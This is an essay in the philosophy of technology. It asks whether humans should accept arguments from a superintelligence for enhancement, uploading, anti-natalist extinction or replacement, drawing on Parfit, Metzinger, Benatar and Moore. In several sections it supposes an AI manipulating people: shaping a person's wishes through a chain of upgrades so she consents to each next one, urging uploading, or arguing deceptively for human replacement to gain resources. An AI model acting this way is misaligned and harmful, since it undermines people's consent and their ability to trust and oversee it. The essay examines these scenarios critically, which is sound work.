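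Parfit thought the continuity that matters for a person is psychological. The University of Kentucky course handout *PHI 350 Parfit* sets out the two kinds of link he distinguished. *Connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering something you did or carrying out a plan you made. It comes in degrees, and a series of direct links does not guarantee one between the first stage and the last. At eighty the teacher may remember being fifty, and at fifty she may have remembered being twenty, but at eighty she may remember nothing about being twenty. *Continuity* is an overlapping chain of such links. It holds between the two ends of the chain even without a direct link, so at eighty she is still continuous with herself at twenty.

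If each of her hundred upgrades leaves most of the direct psychological links in place, the silicon being at the end is continuous with the piano teacher but may have no direct connection with her. Parfit thought that connectedness was perhaps more important than continuity, and in *On "The importance of self-identity"* (Parfit, 1971), he suggests that we may be justified in caring less about our future selves when our connections to them are weak. He also describes a single life as containing successive selves. On that description, the premise that each step leaves her in existence is true only in the sense that each self survives into the next, and the first self has very little stake in the last.

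The arithmetic is simple. Suppose each step keeps 99% of what she values about herself and her life. After 100 steps the share left is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or about 37%. Half has gone by the 69th step, and after 500 steps less than 1% remains. At no point does she see a large loss, because she compares each step with the one before it and always finds that she is keeping 99%.

The figures are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If each step kept 99.9%, a hundred steps would leave about 90%. The calculation also assumes that everything she values is equally exposed. If half of it were off limits, say her love for her children and her sense of humour, and the rest eroded at the original rate, about 68% would remain. Whether anything is protected from every step therefore matters more than how small each step is.

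Losing 63% of what you value may not be a disaster either. A man of forty has probably lost most of what he cared about at fourteen, and few of us think he should have stayed fourteen. Bostrom points out that education can transform someone's intellectual life without anyone thinking the original person has ended, and he thinks we can survive larger changes when they add capacities than when they remove them. The gains might also be worth more than the losses. Suppose each upgrade gives the teacher something new, worth 2% of what she valued at the start, and later upgrades don't reduce the value of these additions. After a hundred upgrades, she has 37% of the old value and 200% in new value, more than twice what she began with.

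To judge what the new goods are worth, Bostrom borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis, on which something is a value for you if you would want to want it when perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. Posthuman pleasures that mean nothing to the piano teacher today could then already be among her values. She can't check now whether they are, and asking the being at the end of the upgrades won't settle it, because, as Blackford observes in *Destiny and Desire*, radical enhancement alters the standards by which we later judge the decision to enhance. The being will probably approve, but it might have approved just as warmly of a bad series of upgrades.

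Weir sees a deeper problem in the usual sales pitch for upgrading, calling it "a kind of philosophical bait-and-switch". Transhumanists promise that *you* will escape death and enjoy the posthuman world, which appeals to us because we care intensely about our own survival. They argue that you would survive because a person is only a pattern of memories and dispositions, which silicon could preserve. But Parfit argued that if this is all a person is, survival in itself does not matter, and we can reasonably place only a modest value on the pattern, and less as it weakens.

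Ernest Sosa replies to Parfit that someone who loves cubes and learns that they are just six-sided solids with square faces should start loving those solids, not stop loving cubes. Weir counters with the example of someone who prizes amethyst for its supposed magical power to prevent drunkenness, then learns that it is ordinary violet quartz. The right comparison depends on whether our concern for our own future rested on a belief in something like a soul. Many people who have never believed in souls are still afraid to die, which makes Weir's comparison less convincing than he thinks. His practical conclusion still holds, because anyone who values the pattern has reason to prefer upgrades that change it as little as possible, and a hundred steps that end in something no longer human would change it greatly.

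### Uploading

Uploading means reproducing the workings of a person's brain on a computer. Unlike the other upgrades, it may destroy the original in a single afternoon. The teacher might go to sleep in a clinic and wake up in the machine, or she might die in the clinic and be replaced by a copy, a new being with her memories.

It is hard to say that this procedure moves the teacher to a computer, because technicians could load her mind onto two. The results would be two different people, so they couldn't both be her, and neither would have the better claim. Parfit concluded that whether a copy is her doesn't matter, because a copy with the right psychological links is about as good as ordinary survival. People who think there is a deep fact about where *they* end up will think this question matters more than anything else about the procedure.

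Weir reports an argument by David Chalmers meant to reassure people that they would survive having their brains replaced with silicon. If surgeons replaced 1% of your brain with a silicon circuit that did the same job, you would presumably survive, because otherwise the everyday death of neurons might be killing you too. The same is true of each further 1%, so you would survive until your whole brain was silicon. Surgeons could speed up the process until it was instantaneous, and you should survive that as well.

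Weir replies that he could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not all of it. Silicon circuits perform the functions of the missing tissue and Lego doesn't, but this difference helps only if performing the same functions is enough to preserve the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Chalmers also expects that friends and family would accept the result as you, but they would accept a perfect impostor too. Chalmers acknowledges the opposing argument that if a digital replica made while you were still alive would not be you, it is hard to see how killing you could turn it into you.

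That last argument gives people a useful question to ask anyone who offers to upload them: if the scan can leave the brain unharmed, what does the customer gain from having it destroyed afterwards?

This argument assumes that the upload is conscious, but consciousness might depend on living tissue or on brain processes that no computer can reproduce. The upload's word would be no better evidence than any other AI's, since it would report that the teacher had woken up feeling wonderful whether or not it was conscious. If everyone accepted the offer and uploads were not conscious, persuasion would have led to human extinction even though nobody had agreed to extinction.

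A superintelligence might claim to have worked out whether people survive uploading, but Weir doubts that it could. If identity is a further fact beyond all the physical and psychological ones, an AI can't discover it by reasoning about those facts, however much computing power it has. It might still discover a great deal about how brains produce consciousness. But people should be wary of an assurance they can't check when it comes from the system urging them to upload.

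### Agar's case for staying human

In *Humanity's End* (Agar, 2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar opposes enhancement that goes far beyond human limits, though he does not reject all enhancement. Bronstein (2010), in a *Book review*, recalls that Agar had earlier defended parents' use of technology to enhance their future children, so long as it widened the range of lives open to the children. Agar thinks valuable experiences are relative to a species, which gives humans a strong reason to remain human. He also warns that the most dramatic ways of boosting our minds could kill us, and that posthumans might tyrannise the humans who remained.

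According to Brennan, Agar developed the case in a later book, *Truly Human Enhancement*. Agar argues that we enjoy human feats partly because we can engage with them. Someone who has run for a bus has some idea of what a sprinter is doing, but no idea of what it would be like to run at a hundred miles an hour. Ordinary scientists would have to accept posthuman science on authority, without understanding its answers. Enhanced people would find their old lives dull and soon forget them. Agar also worries about moral status. Rocks have none, sheep have some and persons have more, so there might be a higher status still, and beings who had it might treat persons as we treat laboratory animals.

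Transhumanists answer the point about value by comparing us with chimpanzees, which cannot grasp what is good about human friendship or philosophy. Bostrom argues that we may be equally unable to grasp what is good about posthuman life, and that some of our own ideals may be beyond the reach of a human brain. Agar replies that we have to choose by the values we have now. That seems right, and it gives the piano teacher a good reason not to give up music merely because she would never miss it. But curiosity is also one of the values we have now, and it gives us a reason to upgrade. So Agar's argument gives us a reason to stay human, though perhaps not one that should bind everybody.

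His worry about the people left behind is harder to answer. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) insists that most transhumanists do not want ordinary humans to die out, and that new forms of life need not displace old ones. Bacteria flourished after more complex cells appeared, and birds and lizards prospered alongside mammals. These are fair examples, but humanity's closest relatives, the Neanderthals and all other species of the genus *Homo*, have died out.

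Even Brennan, who sides with the transhumanists and defends the gradual route, does not claim that it loses nothing. He admits that posthumans might care about us roughly as much as we care about *Homo erectus*, which vanished more than 100,000 years ago. He accepts this as a real loss to humanity but argues that progress people had chosen together would be worth it.

### Telling an upgrade from a replacement

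A teacher's first hearing implant is plainly an upgrade. If an AI turned her into a being with none of her memories or concerns and gave it her house, the AI would have replaced her, even if it called the change an upgrade. Whether a change upgrades or replaces her depends largely on the process that leads from the person she was to the being that results.

She has to give informed consent to more than the next step. Someone who agrees to a better memory has not agreed to become indifferent to music, even if the designers could foresee that one would lead to the other. Consent is particularly difficult for Brennan because he would give some of the enhancements before birth or in the first years of life, when nobody can consent. He chooses this period because people later remember almost nothing of it, so the changes would not disrupt an adult's identity. In this version, the people who agree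 to the programme also never become posthuman. They grow old and die, and their altered children take over. That may be no worse than what happens in every generation, but the argument can no longer rely on the comforting premise that each step leaves the same person in existence.

Reversibility matters because early judgements will often be wrong. Brennan wants long pauses between steps and the option to end the project at any time, which would limit the damage. But ending the project would not by itself undo the changes already made. Surgeons might remove an implant without restoring the interests that faded while it was in place, and the altered person may not want them restored. The best evidence would come from early users who did go back and could compare the two conditions.

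People must also be free to refuse. Bostrom holds that they should have the right to choose which enhancements to use, if any. That right means little if employers hire only the enhanced. Brennan considers a group that shuns enhancement as the Amish shun much modern technology, and grants that it would fall behind. He would let its members catch up all at once if they wished, after a full assessment, and accepts that someone who did so might in effect "psychologically euthanise" herself. If she does it because she can no longer earn a living unenhanced, it is doubtful that she chose freely.

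Bostrom distrusts central planning of the direction upgrades take, citing eugenics and Soviet attempts to make better people, while Brennan wants a democratic decision at every stage. Both seem to picture humans deciding what to build. If a superintelligence designs the upgrades, people may choose freely among its options at every step without ever choosing the overall direction.

The upgrades could also change the people who are choosing them. Suppose the teacher's twelfth upgrade relieves her grief for her dead husband and, as a side effect, makes her less attached to the past in general. The thirteenth offers faster thinking in exchange for some old memories. She accepts without much regret, though she would have refused a year earlier. An AI that understood her well enough could arrange the whole series so that each change made her welcome the next. Only the first of her hundred signatures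 would then come from someone the AI had not yet altered, so together they would show much less consent than they seemed to. We would not trust a patient's consent to a second operation if the surgeon had used the first to make her more willing to sign.

A single system that designed every upgrade, foresaw how each would change a person's wishes and preferred a particular outcome would be much closer to a manipulator than ordinary influences are, even if it never lied to her. Teachers, spouses and novelists also change what we want, and we don't usually think this spoils our later choices. But they influence us in different directions, they mostly can't predict the result, and we can walk away from them. If the system redesigned her brain directly, as in a variant Thomas Metzinger considers, it would not need to persuade her of anything.

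One partial remedy is to describe the whole series of upgrades, including its likely end, to people who have not had the first one, and to give their judgment more weight than that of people who have had sixty. The teacher might well accept the first twenty upgrades and refuse the rest. This would work only if the AI had not already spent years shaping her wishes in conversation before anyone offered her an implant.

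## The argument that not existing would be better for us

A superintelligence could argue that human life holds so much suffering that it would be better if no new human lives began. This argument doesn't require anything to replace us, so someone who distrusts machine successors and refuses implants may still listen to it. Philosophers call the view that bringing new people into existence is wrong or bad *anti-natalism*. Metzinger (2017), in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, imagined a superintelligence reaching this view out of kindness.

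### Metzinger's thought experiment

The superintelligence in the scenario reasons better than any human, about morality as much as anything else, and people accept it as a moral authority. It has not gone rogue. It respects human interests and the values we gave it, and it already gives us good political advice. Then it studies us and reaches four findings:

1. Suffering and frustrated desires fill far more of our lives than we notice. Living creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance.
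2. Suffering is not just happiness with the sign reversed. It brings an urgent need for change and a feeling of losing control, which is why most of us think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. The machine infers that we value preventing suffering above creating joy, though we had never spelled this out.
3. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
4. We cannot see where this leads because of *existence bias*, Metzinger's name for an evolved drive to go on existing, which distorts our judgement of whether life is worth it.

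In Metzinger's scenario, the superintelligence concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth. It might explain how our brains produce the bias, then gently try to convince us that it is time for biological life to come to a peaceful end. Metzinger asks how we would argue against it.

He offers the scenario as a tool for thinking about risk, not as a prediction, and gives it no probability. The machine threatens our survival because it takes our values seriously, not because its goals are badly specified. The first finding might be false, or we might make it false by using meditation, new drugs or changes to our brains to give ourselves lives with a positive balance (he calls this Scenario 2). He leaves open whether the machine would give preventing suffering absolute priority over happiness or only more weight. He also doubts that the machine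 would persuade many people. He thinks most humans could never accept its conclusion and would immediately declare war on the machine.

Metzinger also doesn't assume that there are moral facts for a machine to discover. Bostrom considers that possibility in *Superintelligence*, in a passage that *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) discusses. If morality were objective and told us to maximise pleasure, the designers of a superintelligence might have to choose between what is best for humanity and what is best for the universe. Metzinger's scenario doesn't involve that choice, because his machine claims only to have worked out what we already care about. This makes the machine's argument harder to dismiss, but it also means that we can show the machine is wrong by pointing to what we care about.

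### Benatar's asymmetry

The best-known modern argument for anti-natalism makes a stronger claim than Metzinger's third finding. The South African philosopher David Benatar thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, however well the life goes. Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, compares a world in which a person exists with one in which she never does:

| | She exists | She never exists |
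|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present, which is bad | Absent, which is good |
| Pleasure | Present, which is good | Absent, which is not bad, because nobody misses it |

Benatar argues that the absence of pain is an advantage of never existing, but that pleasure is no advantage of existing, because someone who never existed wouldn't be deprived of it. He concludes that existence has a drawback and no advantage to offset it. His critic David Boonin imagines a Lucky Child who will have a million units of pleasure and 100 units of pain. Most of us would subtract the pain from the pleasure and call the child fortunate, but Benatar counts the pain against her existence without counting the pleasure in its favour.

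Benatar argues that his asymmetry best explains four judgements that he thinks most people share. The first is that we have a duty not to create a miserable child but no duty to create a happy one. The second is that it is odd to have a child for the child's own sake, but not odd to avoid having one for its sake. The third is that parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had her, but nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that she was never born. The fourth is that we are sad about people suffering in distant places, but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

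Rivka Weinberg, another philosopher, offers a different explanation, which is that only those who exist at some time have interests. If we create the miserable child, somebody has a complaint, but nobody does if we don't create the happy one. Benatar replies that she considers only what happens when we fail to do the supposed duty. If we do create the happy child, somebody benefits, so she still needs a reason to care more about harms than about benefits. That is a good reply, but the reason need not be his. Perhaps parents have stricter duties to avoid harm than to confer benefits, in which case a happy life could still be better than none. Benatar points out that only the first of his four judgements is about duties. But the others are less secure, because people do say that they had a child for the child's sake. When David Spurrett pointed this out, Benatar dismissed it as the view of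 people unschooled in these matters. That response is awkward because Benatar had himself appealed to what most people accept.

The comparison itself has a deeper problem. Benatar calls the absence of pain "good" only in the sense that it is better than the pain, judged by the interests of the person who would otherwise exist. Judged by those same interests, having pleasure is also better than not having it. He says the absence of pleasure is no worse because nobody is deprived, but nobody is relieved by the absence of pain either. If the person's interests count in a world where she never exists, they should count for pleasure as well as pain.

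Benatar holds that we should be indifferent between never existing and a life that contains only good. Campbell Brown points out that, oddly, this means that if we removed all the Lucky Child's pain and left her the million units of pleasure, her life would still be no better than never existing. Draper (2023), in *Benatar and Beyond*, accepts the asymmetry but denies that "better never to have been" follows from it. The critics disagree about which step of the argument fails, but it is much easier to believe that at least one does than to accept the conclusion.

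Metzinger's third finding, that nobody suffers from not existing, is true and does not depend on the asymmetry. But nobody enjoys not existing either, so the finding gives us no reason to prefer nonexistence. The case for extinction has to rest on the claims that we suffer more than we enjoy and that suffering matters more than enjoyment.

### Whether suffering outweighs joy

How much more does suffering matter? Suppose, with invented figures, that a life contains 70 units of joy and 30 of suffering, and that each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of joy. The life is good on balance when

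70 > *w* × 30, which means *w* < 2.33.

Someone could give suffering twice the weight of happiness and still think a life worth starting. They would have to give suffering absolute priority to reject every life that included a headache, and our sense that suffering is urgent doesn't support that. We are right to help the injured before planning a concert, but that priority applies to people who already exist. It doesn't show that a life with injuries in it should never have begun.

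Benatar has a better test, which is to ask whether you would accept an hour of the worst pain imaginable in return for 23 hours of the most sublime pleasure. He says most people refuse. If they are right, the pain outweighs the pleasure, and some lives that contain a great deal of pain like this may well not be worth starting. But most people's days do not include an hour of such pain, so we can learn little from the test about ordinary lives.

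Most people would reject the first finding if asked about their own lives. Benatar, who makes much the same claim about suffering, concedes in an interview, Farsight's *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, that most people think their lives are a net good. He discounts their opinion because we recall the good more than the bad and expect things to go better than they will. We also adapt, so someone who loses the use of his legs is miserable at first but later rates his life almost as highly as before. And because we judge our lives by comparison with other people's, we overlook what is bad for everybody, such as illness and the prospect of death.

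These biases may well be real, but they don't establish Benatar's conclusion. If your bathroom scale reads too high, you can't conclude that you are underweight without knowing how far off it is. Comparing ourselves with others also makes us overlook what is good for nearly everybody, such as food and company. Benatar adds that most people rate their quality of life as above average, which he calls impossible. It is possible, because a minority with dreadful lives would pull the average down and leave most people above it. Most people cannot be above the *median*, the level that half of them fall below.

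Adaptation may not be an error. If the man who lost the use of his legs feels cheerful again, his life feels better despite his loss. Benatar allows that thinking well of your life can improve it. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, gives the example of a person whose future is worth −20 units but whose cheerful outlook adds 30, for a total of 10. Leak thinks that if life is as bad as Benatar says, few people could be cheerful enough to make up for it. But that assumes life is that bad, which is what we were trying to find out.

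Benatar objects that contentment can be misleading. He argues that it would be wrong to breed a slave who suffers great hardship, even if the slave were engineered to be happy as a slave. That is true, but Benatar stipulates that the slave suffers greatly, and nobody has shown that the contented majority do.

The appeal to bias can also make the first finding impossible to test. Metzinger suggests that without existence bias, suffering would get much more weight than surveys and psychological studies give it. But if contented people are showing their bias and miserable people are seeing clearly, no survey could count for or against him. A fairer test would ask people at random moments how they feel right then, which leaves less room for memory and comparison. It would also leave less room for existence bias, because a drive to stay alive explains why someone clings to life but not why she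 says she is enjoying her lunch. Perhaps a superintelligence with better measurements could show that most of our moments are bad, but it would need to produce those measurements and could not use our disagreement as a substitute.

### Explaining away the wish to live

The argument from existence bias is what philosophers call a *debunking* argument. It tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Animals that strove to stay alive left more descendants than animals that didn't care, whether or not their lives were pleasant. Evolution would therefore have given us a strong wish to live even if life were miserable, so the wish seems to be no evidence that life is good. But debunking our confidence in life would leave us unsure whether life was worth living, rather than convinced that it wasn't. If you discover that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees, you stop relying on it,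 but you have no reason to conclude that the room is cold.

The same kind of explanation also casts doubt on the machine's second finding. Ignoring a lion can kill an antelope, while missing one meal usually won't, so natural selection would favor animals that feel pain and fear more urgently than pleasure, whether or not pain and fear matter more. Yet Metzinger's superintelligence treats the urgency of suffering as a clue to our deepest values and the wish to live as a distortion of them. If an evolutionary origin discredits the wish to live, it should also discredit the sense that suffering matters more than joy.

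A defender of Metzinger could reply that we don't need intuition to know that pain is bad, since anyone who touches a hot stove feels it directly. That is plausible, but we also feel directly that joy is good. The argument works only if suffering counts for much more than joy, and we can't learn from a burned hand how much joy would make up for the pain.

Metzinger's rejection of moral facts makes it harder still to call the wish to live a mistake, because there are then no such facts for the wish to lead us away from. Our interests depend instead on what we want and would want on reflection, and few things matter more to most of us than going on living. The wish can be a bias when it defeats a person's other aims, as when a dying man insists on a hopeless treatment that ruins his last month with his family. But that doesn't show that a healthy woman of thirty who wants to reach eighty is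 confused.

Existence bias, as Metzinger defines it, makes us prolong our *own* lives, but an anti-natalist machine asks us to stop having children, which need not shorten anyone's life. The bias might still make us too optimistic about the lives our children would have. But if the bias is as strong as he says, the argument will persuade very few people.

### Gloor's reply

Lukas Gloor, who writes about reducing suffering, agrees with much of this outlook. He sees many reasons to put reducing suffering before creating happiness, and he finds merit in the idea of existence bias. But in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment* (2017), he argues that the scenario assumes too much at the start. He thinks there is probably no uniquely correct way to teach a machine ethics, so its designers must first decide what they mean by "ethics", and that decision may determine what the machine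 concludes.

A machine might learn our values from *revealed preferences*, meaning what our choices show. It would see people looking after their health and having children, and would have no way to conclude from those choices that they were biased. Or it might work from *extrapolated preferences*, meaning what we would want if we were better informed and more consistent. It could then reach Metzinger's conclusion or others, because there are many ways to make a person's preferences consistent. Suppose a father hates suffering and wants a second child. One procedure would treat his wish for a child as an obstacle to his compassion, while another would treat compassion as part of the family life he wants, and either result could be presented as his true values.

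Gloor also objects to judging lives only by how they feel, because this leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning. A composer may spend three miserable years on an opera and be glad she did. Metzinger's machine counts frustrated desires as well as pain, but it could still give too little weight to her finishing the opera.

Gloor thinks we might accept the result if the machine could eventually persuade us through argument, without trickery, that its reasoning matched what we care about on reflection. If most of us still vehemently disagreed, we could reasonably say that it had found only one interpretation of what we *should* value, and that this interpretation depended on its designers' choices. Metzinger's own prediction of a war therefore counts against the machine's claim to speak for us, though not decisively, because majorities have had serious moral blind spots before.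 Gloor leaves open whether we would allow such a machine to reach a conclusion like this or rule it out in advance.

Gloor would rather aim for a future that people with very different values could support, with comparatively little suffering and with safeguards against disaster. Universal anti-natalism would probably not win such broad support. Metzinger's Scenario 2, in which technology abolishes suffering, could, and Gloor would still let rock climbers feel moments of fear and aching muscles.

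A system that understood our suffering so well could presumably do a great deal to relieve it, which is a serious difficulty for the machine's advice. Benatar answers hopes of this kind by pointing out that people had children for thousands of generations before anaesthesia existed. He doubts that the prospect of its eventual discovery could have justified all the amputations performed without it. But in Metzinger's scenario the superintelligence has already arrived, so the wait for relief might be short. Metzinger's remaining worry is that wild animals would go on suffering even if every human became a contented Buddha, but human extinction wouldn't end their suffering either.

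### From not having children to killing

Accepting the whole argument would still not give anyone permission to kill. Benatar's claim is about starting lives, and he holds that people who already exist have an interest in continuing to live. Torres reports that Benatar distinguishes a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children, from a "killing-extinction", and accepts only the former. Benatar also rejects coercive policies against having children. Lougheed (2026), in *Should anti-natalists strive to improve the world?*, goes further, saying that even if no lives are worth starting, many are worth continuing, so an anti-natalist can reasonably hope to live much longer. Similarly, someone can regret buying a house that needs constant repairs and still have good reason to stay in it.

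Some philosophers doubt that the distinction between starting and continuing a life matters so much. DeGrazia (2010) questions its significance in *Is it wrong to impose the harms of human life?*, while rejecting anti-natalism altogether. Leak argues that the distinction fails on Benatar's own premises, because death is bad for someone mainly when it takes away future goods. If her future is mostly bad, as Benatar's account of life implies, death prevents more harm than good. Benatar answers that death is also bad because it annihilates the person, and Leak replies that this loss would not outweigh the harm death prevents.

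Leak's argument is about what is good or bad for a person, and he explicitly draws no conclusion about what anyone should do. It also depends on Benatar's very bleak estimate of ordinary lives. The evidence does not establish that estimate, so the argument can equally be taken as a reason to reject it. Even when something would benefit a person, others may not force it on her. For example, a surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, however much the operation would help. A machine that killed people who wanted to live would wrong them even if it had calculated their future happiness correctly.

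A voluntary end would also involve suffering. Benatar expects the last people to be miserable, with no new generation coming after them. He says that having more children to spare them this would be a kind of Ponzi scheme, in which each generation suffers to keep the previous one comfortable. Yet Torres reports that Benatar has also accepted that creating some new people might be justified to ease the final generation's lives. In Torres's version of a voluntary end, our species takes about 120 years to die out, and a machine devoted to minimising suffering would have to count the misery of those years too. If some people went on having children, a machine that respected Benatar's limits could only keep talking to them.

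## Whether to believe an argument you cannot refute

The published arguments for replacement, for upgrading and against having children all have weak points that a patient reader can find. A superintelligence might produce an argument with no weak point, or one whose weak point no human could find. Suppose it gives the energy minister an argument for replacement that rests on three premises. Each premise looks true, the conclusion follows from them, and after three months of looking she still can't find a flaw. The AI points out that she accepts the premises and the logic, and asks why she still refuses.

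### Running the argument backwards

Someone who can't refute an argument for human extinction or replacement can still reject its conclusion. If the argument is valid, the conclusion must be true if the premises are, so she can't accept all the premises and also reject the conclusion. But validity doesn't determine which she should give up. She can start from her belief that humanity should not die out or be replaced, and infer that at least one of the premises is false, even though she can't say which.

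The philosopher G. E. Moore made this move famous by using it against sceptics who doubt that anything exists outside our minds. He held up his hands, said that here was one hand and here was another, and concluded that the external world exists. In *Philosophical Papers*, Moore (1962) insists that this was a perfectly rigorous proof, because the premise differed from the conclusion, he knew the premise to be true, and the conclusion followed. The proof doesn't show where the sceptic went wrong. Moore answered an argument of Bertrand Russell's by saying only that he was more certain of knowing that the thing in front of him was a pencil than of any one of Russell's four assumptions, let alone all four.

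Probability theory limits what the minister can coherently believe. Her doubt about a statement is the probability she gives to its being false. Adams and Levine, writing on uncertainty in deductive logic, state the theorem that doubt about the conclusion of a valid argument cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. If she gives each of the three premises 90%, her doubts add up to 30 percentage points, so she must give the conclusion at least 70%. If she gives the conclusion only 1%, her doubts about the premises must add up to at least 99 points. She could then give all three premises 67%, or give two of them 95% and the third 11%, but she could not coherently give all three 90%.

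So she has to change at least one of her beliefs, but logic alone doesn't determine which. She may raise her confidence in the conclusion to 70%, or decide that the premises are less plausible than they seemed.

The theorem also shows why she should be wary of long arguments. If she is 90% confident in each of ten premises, her doubts add up to 100%, and the conclusion could have a probability of zero. Similarly, each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, but it doesn't follow that all of them will.

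### When the reversal is reasonable

A believer in astrology could run every astronomer's argument backwards, so the move can't always be reasonable. McPherson (2009), in *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism*, proposes five things to compare when a surprising argument conflicts with a familiar belief:

- how confident we are of each;
- whether people with no training in philosophy accept the surprising view;
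- how much else we would have to stop believing;
- which side fits our most trusted ways of finding things out;
- whether somebody can plausibly explain the familiar belief away.

Moore's belief that he has hands meets these standards very well. A man might rap on a brick and say that it is obviously solid, so physicists must be wrong to call it mostly empty space. His claim meets the standards less well, even though he is confident and most people would once have agreed with him. Experiments have a much better record than our impressions of solidity, and he has probably confused being solid with having no visible holes.

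McPherson thinks the reversal is weaker in ethics than in Moore's own cases, mainly because moral beliefs are easy to explain away. Disgust affects our moral judgements, and so does self-interest, as when a union leader changes his views after a promotion to management. Powerful people also have reasons to shape what everyone else thinks is right. McPherson still allows that a reversed argument may defeat a fairly weak opponent, and he doesn't conclude that we should give up our moral beliefs whenever someone argues against them.

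The minister's belief that humanity should not make way is confident and widely shared, but she is not impartial, since she belongs to the species that would go. The AI's premises can be doubted on similar grounds. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why ideas like this spread, suggests that people who build AI while knowing its dangers are under strain because they want to think of themselves as good, and that believing replacement would be a fine thing relieves the strain. That wouldn't make the belief false, but it is a reason to trust its appeal less. McPherson's worry about powerful interests also applies to a persuasive AI. If the minister became confident of the premises during three months of conversation with the AI, she has some reason to trust that confidence less than the convictions she already had.

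How firmly she can reject the argument also depends on what the AI asks her to accept. It would be wrong to kill eight billion people who want to live, and few moral beliefs are more secure than that. It is much less certain that it would be wrong for humanity to dwindle by free choice. People who hold the equivalence view already think it wouldn't be, and a minister would need a better reason than distaste to give their view only a 1% chance.

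### What being convinced is worth

Her failure to find a flaw still seems to count for something. How much it counts for depends on how often the AI would have convinced her if it had been wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts it like this:

P(right, given that she is convinced) = P(right) × P(convinced if right) ÷ P(convinced)

Suppose a listener gave the conclusion a 1% chance before the conversation. Out of 10,000 conclusions that seemed equally unlikely to her, 100 would be true and 9,900 false. A brilliant speaker who could convince her of 95% of the true ones and 90% of the false ones would win her over to 95 true conclusions and 8,910 false ones. Being convinced by this speaker should therefore raise her estimate from 1% to 95 in 9,005, or about 1.1%. A clumsier speaker who could convince her of 50% of the true ones and 5%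 of the false ones would win her over to 50 true conclusions and 495 false ones, so being convinced by that speaker should raise her estimate to 50 in 545, or about 9%.

These figures are all invented, but they show how a speaker can become more persuasive and deserve less belief, because to persuade people, a brilliant speaker depends much less on being right than a clumsy one does.

A defender of the AI could fairly object that a superintelligence would also know far more than the clumsy speaker. If it argued only for conclusions it had honestly found to be true, its support for replacement would be strong evidence that replacement was right. But an AI that wanted the farmland would argue for replacement whether or not replacement was right. The minister can't tell from the argument which kind of AI she is talking to. She would need other evidence that it was honest, perhaps from people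 who had studied how it was trained and what goes on inside it.

Scott Alexander describes a human version of her problem in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's revision of ancient history and thought it obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, and then the rebuttals to those, and each seemed just as obviously correct. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who were almost as convincing. One traced Noah's Flood to the fall of Atlantis and another to a change in the Earth's orbit, and they couldn't all be right. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history, and he now accepts what the professors say. If someone shows him a brilliant new theory of the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes complete sense and refuse to change his mind. He still trusts his own reasoning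 on most other subjects.

The minister could try a similar test. She could ask the AI to argue as well as it can that humanity must never accept extinction or replacement, and then that only whales should inherit the Earth. If it convinces her each time, she will know that being convinced by it on this question is almost no evidence that its conclusion is true. If it fails, she will have learned less, because it may have argued badly on purpose.

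The philosopher Jeremy Fantl goes further than Alexander. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind*, he argues that you can still *know* something after studying an argument against it and finding no flaw. He thinks being an amateur even helps, since amateurs should expect to meet misleading arguments that they can't fault. The reviewer thinks this is the wrong explanation of why an amateur can dismiss such an argument. If a logician shows an ordinary person a seemingly flawless proof that a contradiction can be true, the person can dismiss it because they have reason to believe that most other logicians reject it. Without that reason, their inexperience should make them doubt their original belief as well. The reviewer also worries that Fantl's view would let people acquire some knowledge and then ignore all further evidence.

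The reviewer's explanation is more convincing but less reassuring for the minister, because every human is an amateur compared with a superintelligence, which may have persuaded the experts too.

### Taking morality on trust

Perhaps she should trust the AI, as the people in Metzinger's scenario trust their superintelligence on moral questions. Brick's *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* describes a split among philosophers over taking moral beliefs on trust. It seems fine to believe that it is raining because a friend says so, but some philosophers think it is bad to believe that eating meat is wrong for the same reason. Others see no problem with relying on a friend's word in both cases.

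Critics of moral deference often say that the person who defers doesn't understand why her belief is true. If she stops eating beef because someone told her it was wrong, she may have no idea what to think about oysters. Defenders can reply that if some moral truths are hard to work out, some people are presumably better at working them out, and the rest of us would do well to listen to them. A father who knows that anger distorts his judgement may be right to take his sister's word that he is being unfair to his son.

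But the father has seen his sister judge other quarrels, and he can tell that she wants nothing for herself. The minister can check the AI's record in medicine by whether patients recover, but that record shows only that the AI understands medicine. Its record in ethics is harder to check, because we would mostly have to compare its judgements with our own, and it argues that ours are wrong about replacement. Even someone who thinks moral deference is acceptable would want better evidence than this before deferring about the end of the species.

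She has followed the argument and each step seems right to her, so she isn't purely deferring to the AI. But if she can't tell a sound step from a clever but false one, she is relying on the AI's honesty more than she realises.

### The slaveholder's defence

The strongest objection to this caution is that a slaveholder could have used it to dismiss the case for abolition. Imagine a planter in 1780 who listens to an abolitionist and can't find a flaw in the argument. He is certain that his way of life is decent, and concludes that one of the premises must be false. His neighbours all agree with him, and he has heard clever men argue for all sorts of nonsense, so he changes nothing. If reasonable people may always respond this way, it is hard to see how an argument could ever correct a moral mistake that a whole society shares.

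Alexander concedes much of this. He says that people who never learn his kind of helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but that only they can discover that something basic is wrong and get everyone else to consider it.

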